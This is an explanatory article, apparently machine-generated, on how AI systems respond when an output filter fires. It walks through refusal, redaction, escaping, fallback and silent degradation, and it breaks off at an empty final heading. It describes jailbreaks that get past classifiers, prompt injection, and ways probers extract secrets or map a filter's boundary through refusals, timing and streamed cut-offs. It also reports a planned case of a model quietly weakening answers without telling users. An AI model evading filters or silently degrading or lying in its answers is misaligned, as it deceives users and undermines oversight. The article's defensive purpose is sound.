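# Redact, encode or refuse: how a system should respond when an output filter fires

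## What happens when an output filter fires

An output filter checks a language model's text before anyone receives it. The filter can be a simple rule, such as a pattern that matches phone numbers, or a second model that scores the text for dangerous content. Companies use output filters on chatbots, customer-service assistants and software agents because training alone does not reliably stop a model from writing things its operator doesn't want to send.

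When an output filter finds a violation, the system can withhold the whole text, remove the offending part and send the rest, rewrite the text so that it does no harm, or pass the request to a different model. Operators have to choose among these in advance, because the filter fires in the middle of a conversation, when no operator is watching.

For example, an insurer's assistant might reply to customers and, after each conversation, write a record for the insurer's claims system in JSON, a plain-text format of named fields that programs use to exchange data. Another driver hit a customer's parked car. The customer asks how the claim is going and mentions having lost the garage's receipt. The assistant looks up the claim file and drafts a reply. Most of the draft is fine, giving the status of the claim and the date of the next step. But it also contains the phone number of the other driver,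 who is a customer of the same insurer, a link, with its markup, that the model copied from a message the garage had sent, and instructions for forging the missing receipt.

### From prompt to delivered reply

An input filter checks the customer's message before the system uses the model's answer. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* says the service checks the message against all the configured policies in parallel. If one of them matches, the user gets a prepared message and the service discards the model's output. *Carolina Guide* (2026) describes an assistant for university policy questions that runs the check even earlier, answering a prohibited question with a templated refusal before it retrieves any documents. The insurer's customer asked an innocent question, so an input filter has nothing to catch.

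Next the assistant fetches the claim file, which brings in the phone number and the garage's link. Some systems have a checkpoint here too. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* describes one that can reject a retrieved passage, or mask parts of it, before the model reads it. Microsoft has a preview feature that scans what a tool returns to an agent. Without such a checkpoint, the insurer depends on the output filter to catch whatever the file brought in.

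When the model writes its response, it may also refuse on its own, without the filter firing. Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* shows the difference. A question about what to do for a cut gets an ordinary answer. A request for help with the getaway from a bank robbery may return an error because the filter blocked it. A request for an offensive joke about Scotsmen may get a polite refusal that the model wrote because of its training. The last two outcomes look much the same to the user, but they differ for the operator, because changing the filter's settings won't make the model write the joke.

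In the insurer's case, the model did not decline, so the draft reaches the output filter. Amazon's service then sends the draft unchanged, sends it with sensitive details masked, or replaces it with a prepared message. Even if the draft is blocked, AWS charges for the generated text and for both checks.

Many assistants send a reply piece by piece while the model is still writing, so the filter cannot wait for the complete reply. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built at Anthropic that updates its score at every token, the word fragment a model writes in one step. The score estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, and the stream stops once the score passes a threshold. *PLLuM* (2025), which documents a family of Polish language models, describes a filter that holds text back a sentence at a time. At the first violation, it ends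 the stream and substitutes a refusal message.

The amount of text the filter reads also matters. The other driver's number is a violation only because of who is asking. It would be harmless in a reply to that driver, and a filter that reads only the draft cannot tell the two cases apart. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, in which attackers got models to phrase harmful answers so that they looked innocent without the question. Its remedy was a classifier that reads the answer together with its prompt. Paid testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts against this classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older pair of separate input and output filters. That is about half the rate, though two events are few to estimate a rate from. The new classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

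### Detecting a violation and responding to it

Deciding what to do when a filter fires is a separate step from detecting the problem. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a design for systems in which several AI agents work together, makes this separation explicit. Each safeguard returns a yes or no with a reason, and a separate policy then decides whether to let the text through, send feedback to the agent so that it can correct itself, pause for the user's approval, or block the text. Commercial products allow the same separation. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, for example, has a setting that records what the filter found without changing anything, which AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* recommends for testing a filter before it goes live.

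A detection doesn't have to lead to anything the user can see. To reduce the compute their classifier used, Cunningham and colleagues put a less compute-intensive one in front of it. This first classifier flagged about 10% of traffic, and each flag sent the exchange to the second classifier. If each flag had triggered a refusal instead, the system would have refused roughly one exchange in ten. Because a flag led only to a second check, frequent false positives from the first classifier were acceptable.

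Detection can also work while the response fails. In the public testing that Sharma and colleagues ran, the classifier flagged the text produced for one participant, but a bug in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens, enough for a short paragraph. The participant therefore seemed to have found a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the safeguards on nearly every question in a field.

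The insurer's draft is also harder to handle because it breaks three rules at once. When safeguards disagree, *MAS-Guard* applies the most restrictive verdict to the whole event. This is predictable and needs no extra model to resolve the disagreement. But if the forgery passage calls for a block, the whole reply is blocked, even though masking would have been enough for the phone number, and the customer does not find out how the claim is going. The system could instead respond separately to each span, or stretch of text, that the filter marked. This only works if the filter can locate the violation, which a classifier that scores a whole reply may not be able to do.

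### Refusal and its three forms

A refusal withholds the whole answer, with or without a message saying so. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms of refusal that a program has to recognise separately.

If a classifier stops the answer, the program receives a successful response with a marker showing that the generation ended in a refusal. The stop can come before the first word or partway through, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises discarding any partial text. If the request fails an input check, including a copyright check, the program gets an error with a code in the 400s, the range web servers use for requests they will not process. If the model itself declines, the refusal is ordinary text where the answer would have been.

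An operator who counts errors will therefore count only the failed input checks. Anthropic warns about this for classifier stops, which even batch jobs report as successes. Refusals that the model wrote are even harder to count, because a person or another classifier has to read the text to identify them.

### Responses that still deliver something

Redaction removes or masks the offending part and delivers the rest. Google Cloud's *Transformation reference* uses "redaction" only for deleting a value. It uses "replacement" for putting a fixed substitute in the value's place and "masking" for overwriting its characters with a symbol such as an asterisk. All three are redaction in the broader sense, as is the label [PERSON] that the Polish system described in *PLLuM* inserts in place of a name. That system can also redact by rewriting. When it is not streaming, it sends the draft back to the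 model with an instruction to revise or remove the offending passage, then runs the check again.

"Encoding" the output can mean either of two largely unrelated things. One is escaping, which rewrites special characters so that a browser, database or command line treats the text as data instead of executing it. The garage's link should be escaped because the customer's browser might run a script that somebody hid in its markup. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, advises developers in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* to treat the model as they would any other user, trusting nothing it writes, and to encode its output for the place where it will end up. The dangerous characters differ from place to place. The secure-coding wiki of the Software Engineering Institute (SEI) notes that a web address, a style sheet and a script each need their own routine, and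 that in some places no routine makes untrusted text safe.

The other meaning is a reversible placeholder, which an authorised system can turn back into the original sensitive value. Google Cloud's *De-identify and re-identify sensitive data* explains the usual method, in which a cryptographic key is used to convert the value into a string of characters, and anyone with both the string and the key can recover the value. Google Cloud also offers one-way versions, which nobody can convert back. With a reversible placeholder, the customer would see only a code in the reply, but the insurer's staff could recover the other driver's number from it.

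Mixing up the two meanings is dangerous. Escaping doesn't hide anything, so anyone can still read an escaped phone number. Replacing the number with a placeholder hides it but leaves markup elsewhere in the text unchanged.

With fallback, another model answers the request that the filter blocked. The second model is usually less capable, so its answer is less likely to give dangerous help. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declines a request, a developer can have the request sent automatically to an older model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. The response includes the name of the model that answered, so the developer's program can detect the switch.

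In silent degradation, the system deliberately weakens its answer without telling the user. Anthropic planned this for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Willison (2026) reported that in the system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model, Anthropic said it would "limit effectiveness" on requests aimed at building frontier language models, without notifying the user. After an outcry, Anthropic made the safeguard visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff".

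Each response would turn some part of the insurer's draft into a line like one of these:

| Response | What the system delivers |
|---|---|
| Refusal | I can't send a reply to this. Please call the claims team. |
| Redaction | The other driver's number is [PHONE NUMBER]. |
| Escaping | `&lt;a href="upload"&gt;Send us your receipt&lt;/a&gt;` |
| Reversible placeholder | The other driver's number is PHONE_8c41e7. |
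| Fallback | (Answered by a different model) Ask the garage for a duplicate receipt. |
| Silent degradation | Lost receipts can be awkward. You may want to look into your options. |

### Three tests for a response

Each response reveals a different amount to a prober, someone who sends many requests to discover a hidden value or the limits of a filter. The label [PHONE NUMBER] hides the digits but confirms that the file holds a number for the other driver. A bare refusal does not confirm that, but it shows that something in the exchange broke a rule. The vague line about lost receipts may reveal nothing, which is presumably why a system would use silent degradation.

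Every filter produces false positives, acceptable outputs that it treats as violations, and the system's response determines how much an honest user loses each time. Sharma and colleagues measured 0.38 percentage points of additional refusals on Anthropic's production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the flag rate to 0.05% in a trial of their finished system on real traffic. Neither rate separates mistakes from justified refusals. Some are certainly mistakes, since Anthropic warns that harmless security work can set off its classifier for cyberattacks. If the insurer's filter mistakes a claim number for a phone number, the customer loses only that number under redaction but the whole reply under refusal.

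The response to a fired filter affects whether the next program can read the output. The customer can understand an apology, but the claims system needs a record with particular fields. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a feature that makes a model's answer fit a preset format, with exceptions that include refusals, where the refusal message takes precedence over the format. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application*, masked output in Amazon's service keeps the structure of what the application sent, while blocked output is replaced with a single prepared text. Masked output is therefore easier for the claims system to process, but it can still be rejected. For example, `{"status": "open", "other_party_phone": "[PHONE NUMBER]"}` is valid JSON, but a claims system that accepts only digits in the phone field will reject it.

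## Matching the response to what was flagged and who reads it

The insurer's draft breaks three rules, and no single response suits all three. The operator can work out most of the right responses in advance from the kind of violation each filter detects and who or what will read the text.

### Four kinds of violation

A phone number or password takes up a few characters, and the system can usually remove it without damaging the sentence around it.

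Harmful knowledge is usually spread across a whole passage. Suppose a filter masked the ingredients in a recipe: "Whisk four [FOOD] whites until stiff, add the [FOOD] a spoonful at a time, and bake at 100°C for two hours." Anyone who bakes will recognise a meringue, because the verbs, the quantities and the order of the steps remain. A reader who asked for the recipe also knows what belongs in the gaps. Masking the nouns in instructions for a weapon can likewise leave the method intact.

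Some text is dangerous only when a program interprets it. A script hidden in the garage's link, for example, would do nothing on a printed page.

Sometimes the existence of a fact is secret. Suppose a man asks a clinic's assistant when his ex-wife will next be there. The reply "Her next appointment is on [DATE]" hides the date but reveals that she is a patient.

One detail can belong to two kinds at once. The other driver's phone number is a separable value, but the fact that this driver has the same insurer may itself be confidential.

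### Who reads the text

A person can work around a gap or a label left by redaction. Which characters are dangerous to a program depends on the program, so NVIDIA's *Agentic Security* sorts the detection rules for dangerous code in NeMo Guardrails, a library for adding filters to applications, by the program that will receive the text. NVIDIA recommends different rules for output that goes into a database query, a Python interpreter, a template engine, or a web page.

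Another model can usually work with labels in place of the original values. In a demonstration from Strathweb's *PII guardrails for .NET applications* (2026), an agent looked up a customer's record, and a filter replaced the email address, phone number and social security number with labels before the model read them. When the user asked for a summary of the contact details, the model put the labels for the email address and phone number in the right places. It also declined to share the social security number, although it had only received a label.

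A model can follow instructions hidden in the text it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. The instructions may be in plain English, with no special characters to escape.

The table combines the four kinds of violation with the three kinds of reader.

| Violation | A person reads it | A browser or database reads it | Another model reads it | Why other responses fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
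| Separable value | Mask or delete it | Leave the field empty, or use a placeholder that fits its format | Use a label or a reversible placeholder | Escaping leaves the value readable. Refusal protects it but wastes the rest of the reply. |
| Harmful knowledge | Remove the whole passage, refuse, or use fallback | Store nothing and return an error | Withhold the passage | Masking words leaves the method intact, and a capable model can guess the gaps. Escaping doesn't change the meaning. |
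| Text that is dangerous when interpreted | Show it as plain text | Escape it for that program, or remove it | Remove the passage | Masking personal data leaves the code in place. Escaping doesn't stop a model from following plain English. |
| Secret existence | Give the answer that the person would get if there were no file | Return the same result as for a missing record | Keep the fact out of the model's input | A mask confirms the fact. So does a refusal that appears only when there is a file. |

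### What current products offer

Several products reserve masking for personal data. Amazon Bedrock Guardrails offers masking only with its sensitive-information filters, so a filter for violent content can block the reply or record the detection, but it can't edit the text. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes one mode that only logs violations and another that blocks them, though in the blocking mode Model Armor returns a verdict and the service that called it has to do the blocking. Masking would not work for harmful knowledge, so leaving it out there loses little.

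The products differ more in how they handle personal data. Bedrock replaces a detected value with a tag such as {EMAIL}. NeMo Guardrails can block the text or insert a label such as [FIRST_NAME], according to NVIDIA's *PII Detection*. Model Armor's basic configuration only inspects the text, but its advanced one can also transform sensitive values.

According to Microsoft, operators can set Azure's personal-data filter to either flag the data or block the entire output, and can choose separately for each category of data. Microsoft's *Azure Language Text PII redaction* describes a separate service for masking. For agents, Microsoft supports only blocking, so an operator can't test an agent's filter on live traffic by only flagging text.

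Where a product offers both masking and blocking, AWS's *AGENTSEC08-BP02 Output filtering for sensitive information* recommends masking most types of sensitive data and blocking the most sensitive ones, such as credentials and private keys, "where masking isn't enough". It doesn't explain why masking isn't enough, but one likely reason is that a filter may miss a few characters of a long key, and even part of a key can help an attacker. Another is that an assistant that prints a private key may be under attack, which makes the rest of its reply suspect. AWS treats repeated detections as a possible sign of prompt injection or data theft.

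The options for dangerous code are less precise. NeMo Guardrails can reject the text or omit the part that triggered the rule, and NVIDIA calls rejection the safest choice and the most appropriate for production. If a model summarises a web page and includes a link to a known phishing site, Model Armor blocks the entire response, so the user doesn't get the summary either. Neither product lists escaping among these actions, so the developer has to add it where the text is displayed or stored. Escaping would not make a phishing site safe to visit, so it is better to block or remove the link.

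Guardrails AI offers more actions than the other four products. Its *Validator OnFail Actions* lists eight, including asking the model again with an explanation of what went wrong, repairing the text by rule, dropping one field from a structured record, returning nothing, and running a function that the developer wrote. While a reply is streaming, the only built-in actions available are logging the failure and raising an error, according to Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*. Guardrails AI recommends raising errors in complex applications because the developer's code can then take a different path depending on which check failed. An operator needs that kind of control to follow the table above.

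None of these menus has an action designed to hide the fact that something exists. The closest is in a different Google product, a builder for agent applications. Google Cloud's *Guardrails* describes a setting called "Say exactly", which makes the agent give a fixed reply when a filter fires. A clinic could set this reply to the sentence its assistant gives about people who have never been patients. This protects the secret only if the two replies match in every respect the user can observe.

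### Several violations in one reply

If a reply contains several violations, the system should deal with them in this order:

1. If the reply reveals a fact whose existence is secret, replace it with the reply that the user would get if the fact did not exist.
2. If it contains harmful knowledge, remove the whole passage. If the rest makes no sense without it, refuse.
3. Mask or delete the separable values in what remains.
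4. Run the filters again on the result.
5. Escape the text for the program that will receive it.

Decisions about the whole reply come early because masking text is pointless if the system then discards it. NeMo Guardrails partly works this way. Each check can allow, block or transform the text, according to NVIDIA's *Rail Outcomes*. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describes checks that run in the order the operator chose and stop as soon as one blocks the text.

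The steps also have to run one after another. NVIDIA's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails* warns that input checks that change the text can produce wrong results when run at the same time. Output checks that edit the same reply would presumably interfere with each other too.

The system checks the text a second time because a repair can fail. Guardrails AI has an action that repairs the text, checks it again, and asks the model for a new answer only if the repaired text fails. Checking twice makes the user wait longer. Microsoft estimates that its filters add about 50 to 100 milliseconds at each point where they check the text.

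Escaping comes last for two reasons. If done earlier, it can hide a value from the filter meant to find it. In Microsoft's example, escaping for JSON turns the name José into `Jos\u00E9`, which a name filter might miss. Masking can also add characters that need escaping. Guardrails AI and Strathweb both show labels in angle brackets, such as `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>`. A browser would treat an unescaped label as an unknown tag and display nothing, so the customer would see an unexplained gap.

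A reasonable rule is to refuse when masking leaves a reply that no longer answers the user's question. The share of words masked is a poor guide. A long summary of a customer-service call can lose twenty names and still be useful, whereas "The other driver's number is [PHONE NUMBER]" is useless to a customer who asked their insurer for the number. It would be better to tell the customer plainly that the insurer can't share it. Guardrails AI gives an extreme example in which a filter for offensive words changes "damn you!" to "you!". If masking often leaves replies like that, the filter is probably too broad. AWS warns that overly broad masking can degrade replies until users start working around the filter.

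In the insurer's draft, the system first protects the fact that the other driver is insured by the same company. It can delete the whole sentence with the phone number, because the customer never asked for the number. This leaves the reply the customer would have received if the other driver had been insured elsewhere. The system then removes the forgery passage, checks the text again and escapes the garage's link. The customer still learns the status of the claim and the date of the next step. Since the customer also needs a receipt, the system could add a prepared sentence suggesting that they ask the garage for a duplicate.

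The record for the claims system needs different treatment. AWS recommends running the same filter on every output path, including messages to other agents, stored memories and logs, because attackers don't always target the reply the user sees. This makes sense for detection, but the response should depend on the destination. The claims system already holds the other driver's number, so masking it there might protect nobody and could make the record unusable.

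The insurer should also confirm that the filter covers that path. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* warns that Bedrock's filter does not check the data a model passes to a tool. If the assistant writes the record by calling a tool, the filter will not block or mask anything in it. When Bedrock masks a reply, the diagnostic trace it returns to the application still contains the original value. A developer who forwards the trace to the customer's browser, or stores it in an open log, would expose that value.

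### When the filter does not fire

All of these responses depend on the filter firing. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that no efficient output filter can reliably fire on harmful output for every possible model and kind of harm. Their proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are sealed messages that their maker can produce quickly but that take everyone else a set amount of computing to open.

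In the standard version, opening the puzzle means calculating r^(2^t) mod n. The solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a large number n. The maker has a shortcut because they know the two primes whose product is n. The assumption is that nobody else has one. Extra computers don't help much, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

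The proof starts with any harmless model and constructs a malicious one that takes about as long to run. A language model normally uses random numbers to choose among likely next words. The malicious model replaces those numbers with a harmful message sealed in a puzzle. The sealed message looks random to anyone who can't solve the puzzle, so the filter can't tell the malicious model's text from the harmless model's. Someone who knows how the model chooses words can recover the sealed message by working backwards from the text to the numbers.

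Giving the filter more computing power doesn't solve the problem. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) attributes many jailbreaks to filters having to decide quickly and with little compute, while the model can reason at length. A slower filter with more compute might catch more of those jailbreaks. But the theorem of Ball and colleagues also covers output filters that run longer than the model, because the proof makes the puzzle too long for them to solve as well.

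The theorem is less useful as a guide to everyday filtering. It shows that an undetectable malicious model can exist, but it doesn't estimate how often real filters miss violations. The proof also counts a text as harmful if the message sealed inside it is harmful, even though a reader with no more computing time than the filter couldn't open that message either. Finally, the theorem is about filters that accept or reject a reply. In this construction the message depends on the exact choice of words, so a system that reworded every reply might destroy the message without detecting it, but it would also alter every honest answer.

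Ball and colleagues acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, as it more or less is with a phone number. They are more concerned about text whose consequences are hard to judge, such as a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that a company exclude clients with certain characteristics. An insurer's assistant could plausibly write such a plan for the company's managers. If the filter missed the discrimination, the managers would receive the plan unchanged, however carefully the insurer had chosen how the system responds to flagged text.

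## How a visible response can reveal hidden information

However well the insurer matches its responses to the violations, the person who sent the request sees the result and can learn from it. People probing the system try to do this, though most customers never do.

### Two things a prober may want

Some people who probe a filter want the protected content, such as the other driver's phone number or the fact that this driver has the same insurer. Others want to learn what the filter blocks and what it allows. For example, someone who wants help forging a receipt may already know that the assistant blocks such requests and be looking for a wording that gets the instructions through.

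A refusal can help a prober find a hidden phone number or a wording that gets past the filter. The phone number is harder to find because the prober has to rule out every wrong number, while many wordings may get past the filter and the prober needs only one. But the operator can move the filter's boundary after somebody has found it, and can't take back a phone number.

### What the prober can observe

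The simplest thing a visible response can reveal is whether the filter fired. Security researchers call a system an oracle if people can use its visible reactions to get yes-or-no answers about something hidden. A model's own refusals can also reveal information this way. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes a model that refused requests containing a fragment of its secret and complied with others.

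The wording of the response can also reveal hidden information. A message such as "Blocked: personal data" reveals which rule the draft broke, and some messages contain the secret itself. In one set of tests in *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), 27 of the 52 leaks were refusals that quoted the protected value while declining to give it.

The text that a system delivers can also carry traces of a secret. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) describes models that were told to hide a secret word and then wrote about something else. The word still influenced their stories. When they were also told to avoid any theme associated with the word, most models overcorrected. One that was hiding "patience" wrote about a furious day trader demolishing furniture. Short jokes revealed almost nothing about the word, and neither did text from the smallest models. A filter that deletes the secret word can't remove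 this influence from a long text.

A refusal is often shorter than an answer, so length and timing can reveal it even to someone who can't read the reply. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) tested an observer who could only measure delays in memory shared with the processor running the model. The observer could detect refusals only if they were consistently shorter than answers and the measurements could be cleanly separated by reply. The model Mistral-7B produced no such signal because it answered most of the forbidden prompts at full length.

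Timing leaks are better understood in databases. The database PostgreSQL can hide some rows of a table from some users. To answer quickly, it may first find all the rows that match a query and then check which of them the user is allowed to see. If no rows match, it has nothing to check and replies slightly sooner. The user gets an empty result whether no rows match or only hidden ones do, but can tell which from the delay. *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (Espiritu and Cash, 2026) explains that PostgreSQL could check permissions first, but that this often means reading the whole table for every query.

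An output filter works in the same order as the faster method, checking the reply only after the model has used the whole claim file. If the system sends flagged drafts back to the model for revision, as the Polish system can, a flagged reply will presumably take longer than a clean one.

When a filter cuts off a streamed reply, the last words delivered also show roughly where the violation was. A filter that can stop at any token reveals this location more precisely than one that releases text a sentence at a time.

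### How much one request can reveal

Information theory measures these leaks in bits. One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Heusser and Malacaria (2010), in *Quantifying Information Leak Vulnerabilities*, group together all the secrets that produce the same visible output. The most a program can leak in one run is the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups. In an example from *NIFuzz* (2025), a program with four possible outputs can leak at most 2 bits.

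If a prober can distinguish k outcomes from a filter, one request reveals at most log₂ k bits. This is because n requests can produce at most kⁿ different sequences of outcomes, and the prober can't tell apart more secrets than there are sequences.

A system that either answers normally or sends one fixed refusal has two outcomes, so its reaction reveals at most 1 bit. If the refusal names one of eight categories, there are nine outcomes and the limit is about 3.2 bits. If a stream can stop after any of 500 tokens, the limit is about 9 bits. Any difference the prober can observe counts, so identical messages sent after measurably different delays are two outcomes. The limit covers only the filter's reaction. When the system delivers a page of free text, there are so many possible outcomes that the limit offers no protection.

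Most requests reveal far less than the limit. Heusser and Malacaria consider a random 64-bit password and a program that reports whether a guess is correct. The limit is 1 bit, but a guess reveals only about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ bits on average, because it is almost certain to be wrong.

Suppose that a model has a six-digit door code in its instructions, and that a prober can watch how the filter reacts to guesses. If the filter reacts only to the whole code, each wrong guess rules out just one of the million possible codes, so the prober may need up to a million guesses. If the filter also reacts to each additional correct digit, the prober can find the digits in order, with at most 10 guesses for each and 60 in total.

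| What the filter reacts to | Most requests needed | Average number | Bits from the first request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole code | 1,000,000 | about 500,000 | 0.00002 |
| Each correct further digit | 60 | 33 | 0.47 |
| Whether the code is below a number the prober chooses | 20 | about 20 | 1 |

All three filters have two outcomes, so the limit in every row is 1 bit per request. The filters differ in how evenly each reaction divides the remaining candidates. The last filter lets the prober halve them every time, which is the best possible with yes-or-no reactions. Twenty such reactions can distinguish 2²⁰ codes, or about 1.05 million, while nineteen can distinguish only half as many.

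*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports an experiment similar to the second row. A simulated filter that blocked text from the training data revealed, piece by piece, about 90% of the secret keys it was meant to protect.

The third row resembles what Espiritu and Cash did to PostgreSQL. Earlier researchers had used the delay to test whether a particular value was in the hidden rows, which is hopeless if there are billions of possible values. Espiritu and Cash instead used each query to test whether any hidden value lay in a given range, so they could keep narrowing the search. They then combined conditions to find which values belonged to the same record, and so recovered entire rows.

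Espiritu and Cash also attacked two text-search systems, Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, which score search results partly based on documents the user can't open. By searching for the beginnings of words, they could recover hidden words letter by letter. Espiritu and Cash concluded that filtering results afterwards is fundamentally flawed when users can make such flexible queries. A language model accepts questions of almost any form, so their conclusion should worry anyone who relies on an output filter to protect a value in the model's input.

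### A proposed price per attack

In *Bits Leaked per Query*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) tried to turn this kind of counting into a general minimum for the number of requests an attack on a language model takes. By their main theorem, a prober who accepts an error rate of ε needs at least log₂(1/ε)/I requests, where I is the number of bits that one reply reveals about the target.

The theorem's minimum can't hold in general. Suppose the target is a single yes-or-no fact, with both answers equally likely, and the reply always gives it correctly. One request is enough, but I is 1 bit, so the theorem gives a minimum of about ten requests for an error rate of one in a thousand.

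The mistake comes in the step after Fano's inequality, which relates the chance of a wrong guess to the information the guesser still lacks. The inequality implies that the prober has to remove most of the uncertainty about the target. For a yes-or-no fact, the prober never has to remove more than 1 bit, however small ε is. The formula makes more sense for noisy replies, where a prober has to repeat a question to be confident of the answer.

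Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a version for a target with K possible values, and this one is more useful:

N ≥ ((1 − ε) log₂ K − 1) / I

Here N is the number of requests. For the door code, K is a million. If each reaction reveals at most 1 bit and the prober accepts a 1% error rate, N is at least 19, close to the 20 in the table. The limit log₂ k is the safest value for I, because a guess reveals more once few candidates remain. But the formula gives only a minimum. The filter that reacts to the whole code also reveals at most 1 bit per request, so the formula again gives 19, although the prober may need a million guesses.

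The formula guarantees no protection against someone probing for the filter's boundary. If they want to learn whether one particular wording gets through, K is 2 and the right-hand side is negative.

Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models to extract their hidden instructions, get harmful answers from them, and recover text they had been trained to forget. When the attack adapted to earlier replies, doubling the information in each reply roughly halved the number of requests needed. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand requests, those who also saw the model's probabilities for each word needed about a hundred, and those who saw its full reasoning needed a few dozen. Attacks that simply paraphrased the same request benefited much less from the extra information.

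These experiments give an operator good reason to hide probabilities and reasoning from a prober. But none of them varied how an output filter responded, so they can't show how much a category label in a refusal would help the prober.

### Why denials leak

Refusals are easier to study in databases, because the system can work out exactly what each answer would reveal. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, give an example from the computer scientist Kobbi Nissim. A database holds three secret numbers. Users can ask for sums and maximums, and a program called an auditor denies any query whose answer would reveal one of the numbers exactly. A user asks for the sum and gets 15, then asks for the maximum, and the auditor denies the query.

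The maximum can't be below 5, or the sum would be less than 15. If it were 7, the numbers might be 7, 7 and 1, or 7, 5 and 3, in any order, so the user couldn't be sure of any of them. The same is true for every maximum above 5. But if the maximum is 5, all three numbers must be 5. The auditor would deny the query only in this case, so the user can infer from the denial that all three numbers are 5, which the denial was meant to hide.

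A denial can also become harmful later. In a variation on another of Shmatikov's examples, each number lies between 0 and 100, and the auditor must prevent users from narrowing any number to a range one unit wide. The auditor denies a query for the sum of the first two numbers, so the user can conclude that both are between 0 and 1 or both are between 99 and 100. The auditor then reveals that the second and third numbers add up to 50, which looks harmless on its own. But this means the second number can't be 99 or more, so the first two must be between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50.

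*Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2013), the journal version of a 2005 paper, presents a solution called simulatable auditing. An auditor is simulatable if someone without access to the data could reproduce its decisions to deny or answer, using only the earlier queries, the answers to them and the new query. The user already knows all of these, so the decision can't reveal anything new about the data.

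In the first example, a simulatable auditor must base its decision on the sum of the three numbers, 15, without looking at the numbers themselves. If all three were 5, giving the maximum would reveal them, so the auditor always denies that query. This also withholds harmless answers. If the numbers were 2, 4 and 9, a user who learned that the maximum was 9 still wouldn't know which number was the 9.

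The guarantee covers only the decision. An answer still reveals whatever it contains, and the time taken to reach a decision may reveal information even when the user could have predicted the decision itself.

### Refusing, lying or doing both

Controlled query evaluation, a related field, also covers systems that lie. In *Confidentiality Policies and Their Enforcement for Controlled Query Evaluation*, Biskup and Bonatti (2002) used a single framework to compare refusing, lying and combining the two. AIhub's *Enhancing controlled query evaluation through epistemic policies* (2024) describes an extension with more expressive rules about what to protect.

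The system keeps a list of possible secrets and a log of what the user is likely to know, including earlier answers. Before it answers, it checks whether the user could combine the answer with what is in the log to deduce a secret. *Selected Results and Related Issues of Confidentiality-Preserving Controlled Interaction Execution* (Biskup, 2016) gives the example of Lisa, a patient with a broken arm and a broken leg. The user knows that a broken arm means a low workload and that a broken leg means high costs. The secret is that Lisa has both. The system can confirm the broken arm, but if it then confirms the broken leg, the user can deduce the secret.

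A system that refuses to answer the second question has to refuse even when the patient's leg is fine. If it refused only when the leg was broken, the refusal would mean "yes". Biskup's rule is therefore to test both possible answers and refuse if either would reveal a secret, unless the user can already deduce the answer. A user who knows the list of secrets could predict all of these refusals, so they are simulatable.

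A system that lies tells the user that the leg is not broken. It only has to test the true answer, because nothing in the reply shows that it has intervened. But it can run out of consistent lies. Suppose the secrets are that a patient has cancer and that the patient has AIDS, and the user has learned that at least one is true. If the system denies the cancer, the user will deduce AIDS. If it denies both, it contradicts what the user knows. To avoid this, the system has to lie whenever an answer would reveal that at least one secret is true, even if it wouldn't reveal which.

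The combined method gives the true answer when that is safe. If the true answer would reveal a secret but the false one would not, it lies. If both would reveal a secret, it refuses. This can be more helpful than only refusing or only lying, because it avoids the extra refusals that the first requires and the early lies that the second requires.

All three methods guarantee that the user can never be certain that any secret on the list is true. For each secret, another possible database in which that secret is false would have produced exactly the same replies.

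How strict the rules have to be depends on what the user knows. Biskup and Weibert's *Refusal in Incomplete Databases* assumes that the user knows both the list of possible secrets and the system's algorithm, which makes extra refusals necessary. It reports that systems can be less strict when users don't know the list, because those users can't work out which answer would have triggered a refusal. In that case, if the system must hide whether a fact is true or false, refusing can give more useful answers than lying while protecting the same secrets. An operator who relies on this has to be confident that the list will stay secret.

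The log also has to include everything relevant that the user knows. If a colleague had already told the user about Lisa's high costs, confirming the broken arm would be enough to reveal the secret. Even general knowledge can matter, as in Shmatikov's example of the equations x + y + w = 1, y + z = 1 and x + z = 1. These have many solutions if the values can be any numbers, but a user who knows that each value is 0 or 1 can work out that x and y are 0, while w and z are 1. A company can't list everything its customers know, so it would be hard to offer this guarantee for a chatbot.

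Biskup and Weibert also show that an honest "I don't know" can leak information. Suppose that "yes" would reveal a secret but "no" would not. In a database with gaps, the system can hide the "yes" by also refusing when it has no information, while still answering "no" truthfully. A refusal then means either "yes" or "I don't know". They found three situations in which the system must refuse instead of saying "I don't know", and proved that a safe system of this kind can't leave out any of them. An assistant with incomplete files faces a similar problem when deciding whether to say it has no record.

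The choice between refusing and lying also affects honest users. Biskup and Weibert point out that refusing keeps every answer reliable, which matters to a doctor choosing a medication, but the user notices a refusal immediately. Lying is harder to notice, but then nobody can trust an answer, and silent degradation has much the same drawback.

### What this implies for output filters

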